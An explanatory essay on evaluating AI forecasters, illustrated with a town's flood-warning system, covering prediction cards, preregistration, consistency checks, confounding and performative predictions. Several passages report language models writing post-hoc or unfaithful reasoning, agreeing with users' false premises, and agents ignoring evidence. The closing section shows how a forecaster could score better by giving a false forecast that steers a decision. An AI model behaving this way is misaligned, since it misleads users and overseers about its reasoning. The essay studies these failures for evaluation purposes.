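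Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that physics-based models still have the advantage for record-breaking events, though the evidence is narrower than it is for ordinary extremes. They also cite a study of temperature and wind in which the better model depended on the user's costs. ECMWF's physics-based model correctly forecast more extremes, which made it more valuable where protection is cheap relative to the damage. Where protection is expensive, ECMWF's AI model was more valuable because it raised fewer false alarms.

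Either kind of model can do better in a single event. *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* (2025) reports that in August 2025 global AI models forecast roughly the right amount of extreme rain, while ECMWF's physics-based model mostly forecast 50 to 70 mm a day near Hong Kong, far too little. The flood town should therefore keep a separate count of its most severe floods and ask what caused them. A hundred correct warnings of 4-metre floods from rain are weak evidence of how well the system would predict a 6-metre flood from a burst dam.

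### Long-range questions and AI progress

A good record on questions that settle within months may not carry over to questions about the next decade. Tonight's river gauge reading is useful for predicting a flood tomorrow but almost useless for predicting floods in 2036, which depend on future dams, land use and climate. A long-range forecaster has to predict changes in relations that a short-range forecaster can treat as fixed. Astral Codex Ten identifies only one study of 25-year forecasts, and it covers human forecasters, not AI systems. An ideal test would remove all knowledge of recent events from an AI system and ask it to forecast them, but leakage makes that hard to do. Until such a test is possible, a long-range forecast can include milestones that can be checked sooner, such as whether construction of a dam begins by 2028.

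Forecasters with a good general record can still do badly in one field, such as AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. One of its examples is a forecast of a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year.

Some experts see nothing wrong with the forecasters' methods. Unlikely events sometimes happen, and advances in AI tend to happen together, so many failed forecasts may reflect a single surprise. Fifty questions with a correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much information as two independent ones, according to the formula for clustered questions. Other experts suspect the methods are flawed. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, which may work badly in a field where growth in computing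 power keeps producing unprecedented results.

The repeated underestimates favour the second explanation. One large surprise can spoil a year's forecasts, but forecasters who learn from it should be about as likely to overestimate progress the next year as to underestimate it. If the direction of each year's error were a fair coin toss, the probability of five underestimates in a row would be 1 in 32. That figure overstates the evidence, because people singled out AI after noticing the errors.

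Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, have hardly any track record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes, which are needed to check calibration. Expert surveys, prediction markets and projections from computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. In two surveys a year apart, the median date by which experts expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Such revisions show that opinions were unstable, but not whether the new date is more accurate. Changing only the wording of the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

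A user might try to correct an AI forecaster's past underestimates by telling it to assume that AI will progress quickly. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that this doesn't work, because the system just raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what faster progress would imply for each.

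## Causal hypotheses written down before the outcome

Two systems can get the same score and behave very differently when conditions change, as the weather models trained with and without strong cyclones did. If a system also gives the reason for its forecast, people can check both.

A prior causal hypothesis is a statement, made before the outcome, of why the predicted event should happen and what else people should see if that explanation is right. On 14 November the flood system gave saturated ground as the cause and predicted a rise of at least 1 m at the upstream gauge. The gauge prediction makes the hypothesis testable, because saturated ground alone would be consistent with almost any flood.

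Someone who explains an outcome afterwards takes no such risk. Once the river had peaked, anyone could see that the water had come down the tributary. That explanation is correct, but the flood that suggested it can't also test it. Presenting such an explanation as a prediction is called "HARKing", short for hypothesizing after the results are known. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) explains that HARKing misleads because a researcher can almost always find something of interest in data with many variables.

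A visible chain of reasoning also differs from a prior causal hypothesis. A model writes the chain before the outcome to explain how it reached its answer, but the chain may not commit the model to any particular observation. Sometimes the model has already settled on the answer before it writes the chain. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls steps constructed to justify an already determined answer "post-hoc reasoning". A prior causal hypothesis only has to come before the outcome, so if the flood system settled on 70% first and wrote its reason a moment later, the town could still test that reason against what the river did.

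### Six fields of a prediction card

Ning and colleagues designed their prediction card for planned changes to machine-learning models, so one field asks under what conditions the change should bring a benefit. For a flood forecast, that field becomes the conditions under which the stated cause should raise the river. A card for 15 November might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Direction | The river will rise at the bridge. |
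| Size | It will peak between 3.8 and 4.6 m. |
| Intermediate observable | The upstream gauge will rise by at least 1 m about six hours before the peak. |
| Conditions for benefit | The effect needs saturated ground. On dry ground the same rain would barely raise the river. |
| What would refute it | The river passes 4 m although the upstream gauge has risen by less than 0.5 m. |
| Counterfactual | With no rain overnight, the river would have peaked below 3.5 m. |

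The river peaked at 4.2 m and the upstream gauge rose by 0.2 m. The predicted direction and size were therefore right, but the result written in the fifth field also occurred, which refuted the hypothesis. The counterfactual is harder to check because nobody observed the same night without rain.

Models rarely supply all six elements unprompted. In one of Ning and colleagues' settings, none of 60 ordinary proposals contained all six, compared with 59 of 60 when the model had to fill in the card. In another, where the model wrote free text and a program extracted the fields, asking for the elements raised the number of complete cards only from 1 to 20 out of 144. A town that wants complete hypotheses should therefore give the system a form with a box for each element.

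### Right and wrong forecasts, right and wrong mechanisms

Checking the forecast and the mechanism separately gives four possible results:

| | The upstream gauge rises as stated | The upstream gauge doesn't rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Flood** | Right outcome, and the mechanism gains support. | Right outcome, wrong mechanism, as on 14 November. |
| **No flood** | Wrong outcome, but the mechanism may be right. The water came, and the system overestimated its effect at the bridge. | Wrong outcome, and no support for the mechanism. If the rain never fell, the hypothesis went untested. |

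A score based on floods alone merges the two cells in each row. But the gauge is only indirect evidence of the mechanism, since melting snow could raise it too. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the gauge would rise if the hypothesis were false.

Suppose that the gauge rises by 1 m with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis holds and 0.3 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule says that

odds afterwards = odds before × P(observation if true) / P(observation if false).

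Seeing the rise multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3. If the flood officer began at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, she should move to 75%. If the gauge doesn't rise, the odds change by a factor of 0.1/0.7 = 1/7, and she should drop to 12.5%. The missing rise is the stronger evidence because it had only a 10% chance of happening if the hypothesis were true.

The officer must write down both probabilities in advance, because if she estimated them afterwards she could make any result look favourable. She also needs a sign that rival explanations don't predict. If the upstream gauge rises on 85% of wet days anyway, seeing it rise multiplies the odds by only 1.06. A gauge on the tributary would better distinguish the two explanations.

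*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also warns about cases where every hypothesis on the list is wrong. For example, a landslide might block the river and produce gauge readings that had a probability of 2% under the saturated-ground hypothesis and 0.1% under the tributary hypothesis. If those were the only two candidates and started at even odds, the calculation would raise saturated ground from 50% to 95%, even though the readings were very improbable under that hypothesis too. Rescaling the candidates' probabilities to add up to 100% can hide the need for a new hypothesis, so the log should also keep the original 2%.

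### Whether a card improves the forecast

A hypothesis could also make the forecast more accurate. Ning and colleagues tested this in 336 experiments, each of which made one change to a machine-learning model and measured the effect on data held back for testing. Artificial learning problems were used in 120 experiments, laboratory tests of chemicals from the Tox21 collection in 72, and public data tables from the OpenML site in 144.

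DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation for each experiment. In separate sessions, the same model forecast the effect, seeing either a plain description of the experiment, the description with the matching explanation, or the description with an explanation borrowed from another case. It made two forecasts under each condition, and the researchers froze them all before opening the outcomes. For the Tox21 experiments, which measured the change in AUROC, the results were:

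| The forecaster saw | Gap between repeated forecasts | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.0100 | 0.0206 |
| Description and matching card | 0.0036 | 0.0204 |
| Description and borrowed card | 0.0041 | 0.0202 |

The matching card cut the variation between repeated forecasts by 64.5%, and a borrowed card cut it by 59.1%. Accuracy hardly changed. The borrowed cards had the lowest error, but the difference was small enough to be easily explained by chance. Across all three settings, Ning and colleagues could not confirm that a matching explanation made forecasts more accurate than the description alone.

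A card can make forecasts more consistent without making them more accurate, because it gives them the same starting number. Suppose the flood system, asked twice, predicts peaks of 3.6 m and 4.4 m. Given a card that says 4.6 m, it answers 4.5 m and 4.6 m. If the river then peaks at 4.0 m, the card has narrowed the gap between the forecasts from 0.8 m to 0.1 m but raised the average error from 0.40 m to 0.55 m. In a follow-up that fits this account, Ning and colleagues gave a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, only parts of the Tox21 cards. The numbers alone reduced the gap from 0.0043 to 0.0025, while the text about the mechanism reduced it only to 0.0038. The comparison was exploratory, so this result is tentative.

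The steadying effect did not appear in every experiment either. In the OpenML experiments, the average gap rose from 0.0100 to 0.0130 with matching cards, though 78 of the 144 cards given to the forecaster were empty because the program had extracted nothing from the explanations. Ning and colleagues later gave Flash the full text of all 144 explanations and still found no detectable gain in accuracy.

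The borrowed cards were also a weak comparison. In Tox21 and OpenML, they came from the same task and the same change, run with a different random seed (the number that sets the chance elements of an experiment). The two effects had the same direction in three quarters of these pairs, so a borrowed explanation was often roughly right. In the artificial problems, where borrowed cards described a different change, the matching card gave a lower error than the borrowed card on one of the two outcomes, but its advantage over the plain description on that outcome could still have been chance.

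A good enough explanation can help, however. For 40 extra cases, the researchers themselves wrote a note stating whether the underlying relation was linear or curved, and Flash forecast the effect of adding squared terms to the model. A true note lowered the average error from 6.39 to 3.80 percentage points, and a false one raised it to 8.15. With the true note, the gap between repeated forecasts grew from 0.77 to 1.28 points, so the forecasts became more accurate but less consistent. The note was a very strong hint because squared terms raised accuracy by 11.4 points on average in the curved cases and slightly lowered it in the linear ones. The result shows that a forecaster can use a correct mechanism it is given, but the test did not measure whether a model can write one.

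The artificial problems give some reason for doubt. Of the 111 explanations there that included a direction, 109 predicted an improvement. The 111 predictions were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 57.7% for always predicting an improvement. A flood system that named saturated ground as the cause every evening might often be right, but like forecaster A, it would not distinguish one case from another.

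### Systems that commit before an experiment

AI agents that do scientific work tend not to test their hypotheses unless required to. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 25,000 runs in eight fields. In 68% of the reasoning records, the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it. In 53% it stated a hypothesis without devising a test, and it revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. A language model labelled the records, and the agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers argue that scoring results alone can't detect these failures. A log of hypotheses written down before the outcome would expose some of them, because readers could see when a predicted sign failed to appear and the agent repeated the same hypothesis the next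 day.

*EvoSCM* builds the commitment into the agent's procedure. The agent keeps about six rival structural causal models, each of which specifies what affects what and by which equations. In each round it does the following:

1. It looks for an experiment on which the rivals disagree most.
2. It records each rival's numerical prediction.
3. It runs the experiment and compares the result with every prediction.
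4. It revises the models that failed, changing as little as the evidence allows.
5. It checks each revised model against all earlier results and discards any that no longer fit.

In one simulated world with an unfamiliar law of force, the agent began with the hypothesis that force is inversely proportional to distance. That model predicted too strong a force at middle distances, so by round 30 the agent had added a factor that weakens the force there. Errors remained at short range, and a further change by round 59 removed them. Because the predictions were on record, their errors showed which part of the law needed revision.

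Across 22 such worlds, an agent using GPT-5.5 scored 75% for explaining the hidden law, compared with 52% for the ordinary agent, and its prediction error was about a hundred times smaller. When the researchers replaced the equations with hypotheses in plain text, the explanation score fell to 48%. Choosing experiments at random lowered it to 47%, and keeping only one hypothesis lowered it to 63%. They didn't test the effect of removing only the recorded predictions, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from committing beforehand. All the tests were in simulated environments, where experiments are easy to run and the true law is known.

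*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes an agent that records each hypothesis and its probability in a log it can add to but not erase. The agent may change a probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It may call a hypothesis supported at 80% or above and refuted at 20% or below. In research on crystal structures, for example, it gave a textbook explanation a 50% chance, tested it, and rejected it when the probability fell to 14%. A comparison agent with the same model and tools spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief.

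Every hypothesis in the log that started above 70% ended as supported, which may be a weakness. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for hypotheses that deserved them, or may have tested the ones it favoured too leniently. Having an outsider choose the tests for those hypotheses could show which explanation is right. The comparison with the other agent used three runs of each. It shows that the agent followed the procedure, but not that its conclusions were more often true.

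### What preregistration has achieved in science

Human scientists have tried the same remedy on a larger scale through preregistration, in which they file their hypotheses and methods, and ideally an analysis plan, before they collect or examine the data. This should prevent HARKing and "p-hacking", which means adjusting the analysis until a result counts as statistically significant.

In some comparisons, preregistered studies had far fewer positive results than other studies. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, cite one in psychology in which 44% of preregistered studies had a significant result, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. They also examined research on psychic abilities, where a registry reviews each plan closely and publishes it permanently. The data supported 16% of 100 preregistered hypotheses and 46.6% of 204 others. If psychic abilities don't exist, tests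 at the usual 5% threshold should support about 5% of hypotheses, so even the registered studies probably had other flaws or missing results. Researchers also chose whether to register, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Other comparisons found no such benefit. van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered ones, although these had larger samples and more often calculated the sample size they needed. Brodeur and Cook, in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, analysed 15,992 test statistics from economics experiments. Registration alone made no meaningful difference, but studies that also filed a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking.

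A vague plan leaves room for choices, and even a precise one has little effect if nobody compares it with the published paper. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science, cites an examination of 459 preregistered psychology studies in which 52% left out a registered hypothesis and 57% added a new one. It also cites a check of 201 preregistered articles in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration. Departing from a plan can be legitimate, for instance when an assumption proves false, but readers need to know about it. For the flood record, the card should state the gauge, the size of the rise and the time, and somebody other than the supplier should compare it with the readings.

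The temptation to search for a good result is greater with AI because another attempt takes little time or money. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that easy repetition makes preregistration more necessary, because a researcher can try many instructions and models until one gives the desired result, and readers will see only that one. This answers the objection that preregistration has little benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". The paper proposes that researchers disclose how many versions they tried beforehand. A flood system could draft 20 hypotheses in a minute, so the log must either include them all, as it must include every forecast, or specify in advance which one counts.

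### When the hypothesis is not the real reason

The main objection to this method is that the stated hypothesis may not have influenced the prediction. The flood system may get its 70% from the season and the bridge gauge, then add a sentence about saturated ground because such sentences often appear with flood forecasts in its training text.

Research on language models shows that this worry is realistic. Besides the cases in which models used a hint without mentioning it, *Opening the Black Box* describes "silent error corrections". In these, a model writes down a mistaken step, corrects it internally but not in the text, and gives the right answer, so the written step cannot have produced that answer. The survey also describes models that go along with a user's false premise, even when they have the correct knowledge, and then write a plausible justification.

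Some of the evidence is positive. *Lie to Me* cites a study in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without that training, though the study tested only one kind of hint. Ning and colleagues cite work by Mayne and colleagues in which models' explanations of their own answers helped predict the models' behaviour.

Even a fully consistent chain of steps could have been made up afterwards, so *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) proposes changing a middle step and checking whether the rest changes accordingly. A tester could replace "the ground is saturated" with "the ground is dry" and have the flood system continue from there. If the system still forecasts 70%, the statement about the ground probably had no influence on the figure.

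The objection can be answered because the hypothesis is also a claim about the river. How it came to be written doesn't affect whether the upstream gauge rises by 1 m, or the calculation that multiplies the odds by 3 or divides them by 7. An officer deciding which channel to drain needs a true account of where the water will come from, and that account is equally useful to her whether or not it produced the 70%.

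The causal hypothesis a system writes down may not be connected to the probability it gives. If it isn't, a long run of correct hypotheses doesn't show that the system will lower its flood forecast for a town when a new dam removes the cause it describes. To find out, the town has to change the inputs and see how the forecast responds.

The hypotheses therefore need their own record and base rate. Suppose the system names a sign to look for on each of 40 wet evenings, and the sign appears on 30 of them. Whether this shows skill depends on how well the simplest alternative, always naming a 1 m rise at the upstream gauge, would have done. If that gauge rose by 1 m on 29 of the 40 nights, the system's choice of signs produced one extra success.

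## Counterfactual logs and predictions that change what happens

The town can change the flood system's inputs and run it again to get a forecast for a night that never happened. A counterfactual log records these forecasts, including the counterfactual from each prediction card. It may also include forecasts for actions nobody took, and estimates of what the river would have done if nobody had acted on a warning. These entries look alike but need different checks.

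| Entry | Flood example | What the town can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for an altered input | With the rainfall forecast changed from 25 mm to zero, the system gives 15% instead of 70%. | The system's other answers |
| Prediction for an action not taken | If operators divert water into the storage basin: 35%. | Outcomes on other days, when operators do divert water |
| Estimate of what would have happened had nobody acted | Operators diverted water and the river stayed low. Otherwise the chance of a flood would have been 60%. | Outcomes on similar days when nobody acted |

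Nobody can check any of these entries against the outcome of its own day. The night of 14 November happened once, with rain and with the basin shut. The town can still test forecasts about actions across many days, provided operators act on some days and not on others. Altered inputs may describe nights that never occur on this river, so testers usually check whether the system's answers are consistent with one another.

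### Consistency checks

In a consistency check, a tester puts related questions to a system separately and sees whether the answers obey the laws of probability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten rules, including these four:

| Check | Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% for a flood and 60% for no flood |
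| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same probability. | 70% for "reach 4 m" and 55% for "reach 400 cm" |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). | 30% for a 5-metre peak and 20% for a 4-metre peak |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 50% for heavy rain, 80% for a flood given heavy rain, but 30% for both together, which should be 40% |

A tester can also change an irrelevant detail, such as the flood officer's name or the order of the gauge readings, and check that the flood forecast stays the same. Some language models failed a test of this kind when they changed their multiple-choice answers after researchers reordered the options.

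Some inconsistency is only noise, since a model may answer 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure how much money a trader could make from it. A forecaster that gives 60% to a flood and 60% to no flood should be willing to pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one that pays a dollar if the river floods and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. It then spends $1.20 and gets $1 back whatever happens. Their measure is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee when the forecaster's probabilities set the prices in a market based on the logarithmic score. For an event given p and its opposite given q, the profit is

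−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

which is zero when p and q add up to 1. Answers of 50% and 60% give 0.01, the level at which the researchers count a violation. Answers of 89% and 1% miss the correct total by the same 10 points but give 0.057, because the measure is more sensitive near 0% and 100%.

The tests covered eight language models, all from 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, broke the negation rule on 58% of the pairs made from prediction-market questions and the paraphrase rule on 56%. Models with smaller violations tended to have better Brier scores, but the strength of the link varied by check.

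| Check | Correlation with Brier score, market questions | Correlation with Brier score, questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Part of the correlation may arise because stronger models do better at everything. Error rates on a general-knowledge test also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, slightly less than the combined checks did.

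If inconsistency caused the forecasting errors, removing it should make the forecasts more accurate. The researchers tested this with a program that asked GPT-4o-mini a related question, worked out which consistent probabilities a trader would use to bet against the two answers, and replaced the answers with those probabilities. The new forecasts broke the chosen consistency rule less often, but they weren't reliably more accurate, or more consistent on the other rules.

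Although a clear violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, passing the checks proves very little. Answers can be consistent and still all be wrong, because the laws of probability hold for every river, including ones unlike the town's. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks, though the conditional check would catch it, since 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. A system that had perfectly learned the behaviour of some other river would pass all ten checks, but it might give 10% on nights when the true chance is 60%.

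Consistency checks are most useful for questions that don't have outcomes yet. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from 900 questions that resolve by 2028, so a tester can find contradictions in a system's long-range forecasts years before anyone can score them.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

"If the basin is open tomorrow" can mean the kind of day when operators choose to open it. The chance of a flood on such days is written P(Y | X), where X is the open basin and Y the flood. The phrase can also mean a day when somebody opens the basin regardless of the weather, and the chance of a flood is then written P(Y | do(X)).

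Suppose that heavy rain falls on 100 of 200 days, and that operators open the basin on most of those days but on few of the others:

| | Basin open | Basin shut |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 32 floods in 80 days (40%) | 12 floods in 20 days (60%) |
| Light rain | 0 floods in 10 days (0%) | 9 floods in 90 days (10%) |
| All days | 32 floods in 90 days (36%) | 21 floods in 110 days (19%) |

Opening the basin lowers the chance of a flood in both kinds of weather, yet floods are almost twice as common on days when it is open. To find the effect of opening it, an analyst averages the flood rates for the two kinds of weather, weighting them equally here because each occurs half the time. The chance of a flood would be 20% if operators opened the basin every day and 35% if they never did. A system that answered 36% for days when the basin is open and 19% for days when it is closed would be perfectly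 calibrated on those conditional questions, but it would mislead an officer deciding whether to open the basin.

Heavy rain is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of the action and the outcome. The averaging works only if the record includes every important confounder and the analyst does not adjust for consequences of the action. For example, comparing only days with the same river height an hour after the decision would hide most of the effect of opening the basin.

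In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a bad economy in 2026 might help the Democrats win that year's election and then continue into 2027. A forecaster could correctly expect a worse economy if the Democrats win, even if their victory did nothing to cause it. Prediction markets can't pay out on whether the victory made the economy worse, because nobody observes how the economy would have fared under the other party.

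Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Astral Codex Ten that an AI system could try to answer the causal question by making many conditional forecasts. It would forecast the economy under each party for every combination of background conditions, such as war or existing inflation, and compare the parties within each combination. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but feasible for a machine. At least one company does something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. The answer would still be wrong if the list of conditions left out an important confounder.

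### Replaying a strategy game

The Forecasting Research Institute lists conditional policy forecasts among its main lines of work. AI systems did badly on conditional questions in its earlier test. Its experts expect them to improve gradually on such questions, and thought they were still worse than the top superforecasters. Measuring causal forecasts requires questions with known causal answers, so the institute uses Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization.

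*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), by researchers at the institute and the University of California, Berkeley, sets out the design:

1. A program plays a game among several civilizations and saves it at turn 60.
2. The forecaster receives a report on the state of the game, with text, tables, histories and map information, and predicts what will happen in later turns.
3. The later turns, which the forecaster hasn't seen, settle the predictions.
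4. For a causal question, the testers load the saved game, change one thing, and compare how the two versions continue.

Testers can also check a single forecast by continuing one saved game 1,000 times and counting how often a city falls, which they can't do with a weather record. Web searches can't leak the outcome, because nobody has published the future of a newly generated game.

Skill at forecasting a game may not carry over to the real world. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark built on Freeciv, cautions that good performance does not "validate policy recommendations for human societies". Astral Codex Ten accepts that the real world is harder to forecast, but argues that the drop in performance from ordinary to conditional to causal questions may be similar in both settings. That is uncertain, because testers can put every important variable into a game report, while in politics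 the main confounder may be one that nobody has measured.

### The confounding gap

Businesses already use AI models for causal questions. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) tested four models that forecast a series of numbers and let the user enter future values of a control, such as a price or a drug dose. A planner enters two price schedules and takes the difference between the forecasts as the effect of changing the price. But the models learned mostly from data in which nobody had set the control at random, so the difference may reflect an association rather than a causal effect.

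Bai used simulated series in which raising the control by one unit raised the outcome by one unit. In some histories a confounder drove both the control and the outcome, and in others the control moved at random. The what-if question was the same after either kind of history. The confounding gap is

average effect estimated after confounded histories − average effect estimated after randomized histories.

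A model that estimated the true effect would produce the same estimate after confounded histories as after randomized ones, so its gap would be zero. In one set of tests, Amazon's Chronos-2 estimated the effect at 1.72 after confounded histories and 0.75 after randomized ones, a gap of 0.97. An ordinary regression, which fits a straight-line formula to the history, estimated it at 1.42 after the confounded histories.

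Bai calculated the gap that regression would show at each strength of confounding and compared the models against it. At the first step after the change, Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-2.5 were 1.3 to 1.8 times as confounded as regression, while TabPFN-TS matched it almost exactly. The first three seem to apply the whole long-run association at once, whereas in a regression forecast it builds up over several steps. Over the whole forecast, their responses were 0.6 to 1.2 times as confounded as regression, so the excess at the first step is mostly due to timing.

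A model without data on the confounder isn't at fault for giving an associational answer, because no method could do better with the same data. Bai therefore also gave the models the confounder's past and future values, which are enough to identify the true effect. Regression's gap then fell to zero. Chronos-2's gap fell only to 58% of its original size, TimesFM-2.5's to 88% and TabPFN-TS's to 89%, while TiRex-2's didn't shrink. In another test, the control had no effect on the outcome, but all four models estimated an effect of between 0.44 and 0.72 when given confounded histories.

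A gap of zero doesn't prove that a model has found the effect. TimesFM-2.5 without its add-on for control variables had no gap because it ignored the control. Accurate forecasts don't prove it either. On an outside benchmark of simulated series, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 forecast more accurately than any other method that lacked inside knowledge of the simulations, but they got the direction of an effect right only 68% and 67% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple regression.

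Bai had preregistered rules for classifying the models, which covered responses 0.6 to 1.4 times as confounded as regression. The excess confounding fell outside that range, so the official verdict was "unclassified", and Bai reports the label for the stronger pattern as exploratory. Bai also records three changes to the plan. One made the immediate response the main measure, after a trial with regression showed that the original measure didn't work.

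Bai further trained Chronos-2 for a few minutes on 3,000 simulated series in which the control moved at random. This cut the gap by about 80% but raised the model's average forecasting error on a standard set of hourly data by 47%. Another version changed the model less and mixed in series like those in its original training data. It cut the gap by 52% to 61%, depending on whether the model was given the confounder's future values, and raised the average error by 1.4%. That met the preregistered target of cutting the gap by at least half while losing at most 5% of accuracy.

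The target was modest. Where the control had no effect, the gentler version still estimated an effect of 0.41, which was down from 0.47 but about as wrong as regression's 0.42. In experiments with real equipment, it underestimated the effect of a fan on air pressure in a wind tunnel and overestimated the effect of a coloured light on a sensor.

### When people act on the forecast

People's response to a forecast can make a correct forecast look wrong. If an officer opens a sluice because of a flood warning, the flood may not happen. A new dam also changes the river, but it does so whether or not anyone reads the forecasts. Researchers call a forecast that influences what it predicts a "performative prediction."

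Suppose the town builds a sluice just above the bridge. On each of 100 evenings, the system gives a 60% chance of a flood if the sluice stays shut, and the town opens the sluice on 80 of those evenings, chosen at random.

| | Days | Floods | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sluice opened | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Sluice left shut | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All days | 100 | 16 | 16% |

The forecasts were about a shut sluice, and on the days when it stayed shut they matched the flood rate exactly. A clerk who compared 60% with 16% would wrongly conclude that the system greatly exaggerates the risk. The Brier score over all 100 days is misleading in the same way. The system scores 0.328, which is worse than the 0.134 of a rival that always forecast 16%. On the 20 shut days, the system scores 0.24 and the rival 0.434. The rival's 16% is how often the river floods when the town usually opens the sluice,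 which doesn't help an officer decide whether to open it tonight.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects the record by counting each shut day more than once. The weight is 1 divided by the probability that the sluice would stay shut, here 1/0.2 = 5. The 12 floods then count as 60 in 100 days. Written out for N days,

estimated frequency with the sluice shut = (1/N) Σ s × y/e,

where s is 1 if the sluice stayed shut and 0 if it didn't, y is 1 for a flood and 0 otherwise, and e is the probability, fixed before the draw, that the sluice would stay shut.

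With the same probability every day, looking only at the shut days gives the same answer. The weights become necessary when the officer acts more readily on some days than on others. Suppose that the system gives 60% on 200 days, half with heavy rain and half with melting snow, and that the true chances with the sluice shut are 90% and 30%:

| | Days | Probability of staying shut | Days left shut | Floods on those days | Weight | Weighted floods |
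|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 100 | 10% | 10 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| Snow | 100 | 50% | 50 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | | 60 | 24 | | 120 |

Counting only the shut days gives an estimated frequency of 24/60 = 40%, which is low because most of those days were the safer snow days. The weighted count gives 120/200 = 60%.

The log must record the probability of each action at the time of the decision. If the officer decides by eye and an analyst estimates the probabilities later, anything that influenced the officer but is missing from the log, such as the colour of the sky, can bias the result. Every action also needs some chance of happening. If the officer always opened the sluice in heavy rain, the log would contain no days of heavy rain with the sluice shut, so there would be nothing to weight.

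The correction makes the estimate much less precise. If the sluice had stayed shut on all 100 days, chance would typically move the observed frequency by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 11 for 20 shut days. Large weights make this worse, because one more flood on a shut rain day would raise the estimate in the last table by 5 points. Analysts sometimes cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it towards the days when people seldom act.

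As trust in the system grows, evidence about it accumulates more slowly. If the officer began opening the sluice on 99% of evenings with a 60% forecast, the town would need about 10,000 such evenings to collect 100 with the sluice shut.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A self-defeating forecast causes itself to be wrong. For example, a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases can lead a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*).

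In extreme cases, no single probability can be correct. Suppose the river will certainly flood unless the officer opens the sluice, that opening it always works, and that the officer opens it whenever the forecast is above 50%. Every forecast is then at least 50 percentage points off, as in the simple version of Oakes's counterexample. If the officer responds more gradually, a correct forecast may exist. For example, if the officer opens the sluice with a probability equal to the forecast, and floods come on 60% of days when it is shut and 5% of days when it is open, then a forecast of 39% produces floods 39% of the time. But the forecaster would have to know how the officer will respond to find that figure.

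A conditional forecast avoids the problem. In the extreme case, "100% if the sluice stays shut, 0% if it opens" is correct whatever the officer does. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast always exists if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the actions it is conditional on. If farmers who hear the forecast also open their own gates, the forecast must be conditional on the gates as well as the sluice.

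A self-fulfilling forecast is harder to notice because it makes itself come true. Suppose a hospital's system predicts that a patient will die, so the doctors withhold an operation, and the patient dies. The prediction goes into the record as a success even if the operation would have worked. Boeken and colleagues cite work by van Amsterdam and colleagues on medical models that are accurate and do harm in this way. The remedy is again to ask for separate forecasts with and without the operation, although the forecast with the operation remains untested if the operation is withheld.

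### Scoring forecasts that steer decisions

Conditional forecasts need a different scoring method, because ordinary proper scoring rules can reward a false forecast. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm that also applies to the town's flood wall. Suppose the town must choose between two repairs. Repair 1 has a 50% chance of lasting the winter, and repair 2 has a 25% chance. The town picks the repair with the higher forecast and scores only that forecast.

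An honest forecaster gives repair 1 a 50% chance of success and repair 2 a 25% chance, so the town picks repair 1, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. A forecaster that falsely gives repair 1 a 20% chance makes the town pick repair 2, and gets a better (lower) expected score of 0.188. The town gets the worse repair, but the record shows only a calibrated forecast of 25%, because nobody tests the false 20%.

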